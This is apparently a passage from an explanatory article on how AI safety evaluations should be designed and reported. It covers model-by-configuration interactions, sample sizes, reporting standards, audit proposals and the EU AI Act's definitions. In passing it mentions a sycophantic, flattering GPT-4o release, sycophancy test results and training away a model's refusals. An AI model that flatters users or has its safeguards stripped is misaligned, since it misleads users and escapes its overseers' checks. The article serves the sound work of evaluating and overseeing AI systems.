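42 = 70 + 6 − 18 − 16

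In the table, A is 16 points above average with a single call, 12 above as a chat assistant and 10 below as an agent. Its weights effect of +6 is the average of these three numbers and doesn't describe any of the systems. A has the best overall average but is the worst choice for building an agent. If weights and configuration didn't interact, A would be six points above average in every configuration, and "A refuses more than the other models" would be true in all of them.

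The weights account for 8% of the variation among the 12 scores, the configuration for 67%, and the interaction between them for 25%. When the interaction is larger than the weights effect, as it is here, a claim about "the model" needs to name the configuration. The weights effect also depends on which configurations the testers chose. If they had left out the agent, A's lead over D would have been 27 points instead of 12.

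The error term covers chance differences, such as which answers the model happened to sample. A leads D by 30 points with a single call and trails it by 18 as an agent, a swing of 48 points. With 300 questions per system, the standard error of that swing is about 5 points if the answers are independent, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Detecting smaller interactions takes many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two systems at the usual significance level, testers may need about 390 answers from each. To detect a 10-point change in the gap between two sets of weights when the configuration changes, they may need about 780 answers from each of four systems, which is four times as many in total. Asking every system the same questions usually lowers these numbers, because some questions are hard for all of them.

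As with the effective sample size, adding configurations can't make up for having only four sets of weights. A claim about language models in general would need more sets of weights, preferably from different companies.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* uses a crossed design, with six models, four set-ups and 2,617 questions for each combination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 changed in opposite directions on the sycophancy questions under map-reduce, which is an example of a large interaction between model and set-up.

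The study also shows how a crossed design can go wrong. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because an older version of Gemini had produced them. Gringras also tested another scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, but the benchmark's strict instructions stopped it from working as intended in all ten cases tried with GPT-5.2. Giving every system the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt may stop one of them from working properly.

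Outside researchers can't run a fully crossed test of commercial products, because they can't put Claude's weights into ChatGPT. They can build several configurations of their own on each company's API, but the results apply only to those configurations. Any claim about the companies' own apps requires testing the apps.

### What a report has to state

Readers can tell which unit a result applies to only if the report describes the unit, and few papers do. Gringras and Salahshoor analysed the full text of 4,757 papers and found an evaluation date in 877 (18.4%). The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding, with no sign of improvement over the years.

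The missing dates affected the researchers' main result. They measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For papers that gave no test date, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication, which gave a median lag of 10.45 points. Changing the assumed gap from zero to 365 days lowered the median from 14.84 to 3.83. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Among papers that did give a date, the median lag was 3.52 points.

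Model names are often just as vague. Researchers classified 8,775 papers from 2025 by the most capable model in each. In 810 of them, that model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others said "ChatGPT" without a version, so the researchers had to guess.

Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to tools. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every part of the configuration that applied to their model. These figures come mainly from applied fields and from papers with freely available text, so the rates for AI safety research may differ.

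A report on a safety test needs at least these eight items:

| Item | What to state | Invented entry for a pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Exact dated name or file hash, and whether users get the same version | The September 14 snapshot, which customers also used |
| Access route | API, other host or app, and the type of account | The pharmacy's website, without logging in |
| Date | First and last day of testing | October 5 to 9, 2026 |
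| System prompt | Full text, including anything that software adds | Text in the appendix; the template adds the date |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits and number of attempts | Temperature 0.7, medium effort, 1,000 tokens, one attempt |
| Filters | Which ones were on, and how many requests they blocked | Input filter on; it blocked 12 of 400 requests |
| Tools | What the model could use, and whether the tools were real or simulated | The live drug database, with no web search |
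| Scaffold | Name, version, steps and limit on calls | One database search and one answer per question |

Outside testers often can't find out which snapshot they tested or what the system prompt said. Writing "unknown" is better than leaving the item out, because readers may otherwise assume that there was no system prompt or that the testers used the latest version.

The report also has to explain how the testers scored the answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a language model to judge whether answers were refusals. If Gringras had searched for typical refusal phrases instead, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

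Several groups have turned such lists into reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological risks. Three of its 28 criteria cover the tested unit. First, a developer must state which versions it tested and whether any of them is identical to the released one. If none is, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in ability. Second, the developer must list the safeguards that were active and describe any attempts to get around them. Third, it must describe the prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold. For full credit, it must also state the limits on time or tokens.

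Some of these details could help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let a developer omit them if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test with complete documentation could still score well.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None fully described how the developer had brought out the model's abilities. All three reports appeared in spring 2025, before the standard, so they don't show whether it has helped.

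One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide a change in a dangerous ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated that it used the single-answer format, but readers couldn't tell from the report that this format might be too easy to separate the two models.

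*STREAM* mainly records what the developer tested. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also recommends reporting who did the testing, what access they had, who paid them and when the result will expire. A result might expire after substantial fine-tuning, a change to a component or a move to a new setting. The researchers scored 20 published evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each kind of information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources, which includes whether they tested with safeguards on or off.

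Almost any safety report would be more useful with an expiry condition. The pharmacy's testers could write that their result no longer applies if the snapshot, system prompt or drug database changes. But the condition works only if someone can tell when it has been met, and companies rarely give outsiders enough information to match a deployed system to its evaluation.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to companies' confidential information. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically once those conditions are no longer met. Automated checks would watch for changes in API behaviour and configuration, while deeper reviews would follow new releases and serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues call these "living assessments".

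Brundage and colleagues also argue for auditing the whole company, which is a larger unit than any in the earlier table. They use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating part of a system as enough to judge the overall risk. For example, a perfect test of a chat app would miss the theft of its weights, or harm from a model that the company uses only internally. This is a good reason to audit companies, but an audit can't replace tests of particular systems, because someone choosing between two agents needs to know how each one behaves. The proposal also depends on access that companies would have to grant. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the two highest not yet feasible.

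Agents and other multi-step systems need more documentation than a single model call. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), who propose a reporting standard for them called ReproEvalCard, point out that repeating a test of such a system can require the prompts, the judging model's settings, a copy of the documents the system retrieved and a record of its intermediate steps. Even widely used benchmarks leave out basic settings. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), the original paper on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, gets half marks for reporting its settings. The SWE-bench paper says that the models always chose the most likely token and had one attempt per problem, but it gives no evaluation date and doesn't name the software that ran its open-weight model.

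Long checklists may be ignored, so Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject without review any paper that omits any of three items from their 13-item list. These are the exact model version, a claim that fits the type of model tested, and whether step-by-step reasoning was on. A separate template for journals instead uses the version and the evaluation date, and the researchers haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The date should be required for work on hosted systems, because if a paper names only an alias, the date may be the only way to work out which version was tested.

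### Which unit the law uses

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. It describes a model as an essential component of a system that needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system itself. Xia and colleagues made a similar distinction that year, using the example of a self-driving car. Testing the car's object-recognition model can't show that the car parks safely, because the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

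The Act's testing duties follow this division. Software for ranking job applicants is generally a "high-risk" system under the Act, and the company that sells it must test it. The company that trained the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties. If the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", these include evaluating it and trying to make it fail. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

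In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as a single general-purpose model. Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and any later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, even after release. A base model, the chat model made from it and all later updates can therefore legally be one model. By this rule, the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 and the version OpenAI restored a few days later would be the same model.

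Under this broad definition, a provider can't escape its duties by giving an update a new name. But "the provider has evaluated the model" could be legally true even if the provider tested a different snapshot from the one people now use.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training away a model's refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of that. The modified model is a different unit for safety testing and needs its own evaluation, but it may not legally count as a new provider's model.

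The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, covers only models with systemic risk, but companies that sign the code agree to consider the software around a model, as far as they can foresee it, when they evaluate the model. Their tests therefore have to match the tools and scaffolds of the model's expected use. They also agree to update their safety report if the model's abilities change materially, for example through further post-training or access to new tools.

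The maker of the hiring software can't substitute the model provider's evaluation for its own, because the software adds instructions, applicants' data and perhaps filters. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. If that documentation includes a safety score for "the model", the software's maker still needs to know which snapshot produced the score and which safeguards were on.
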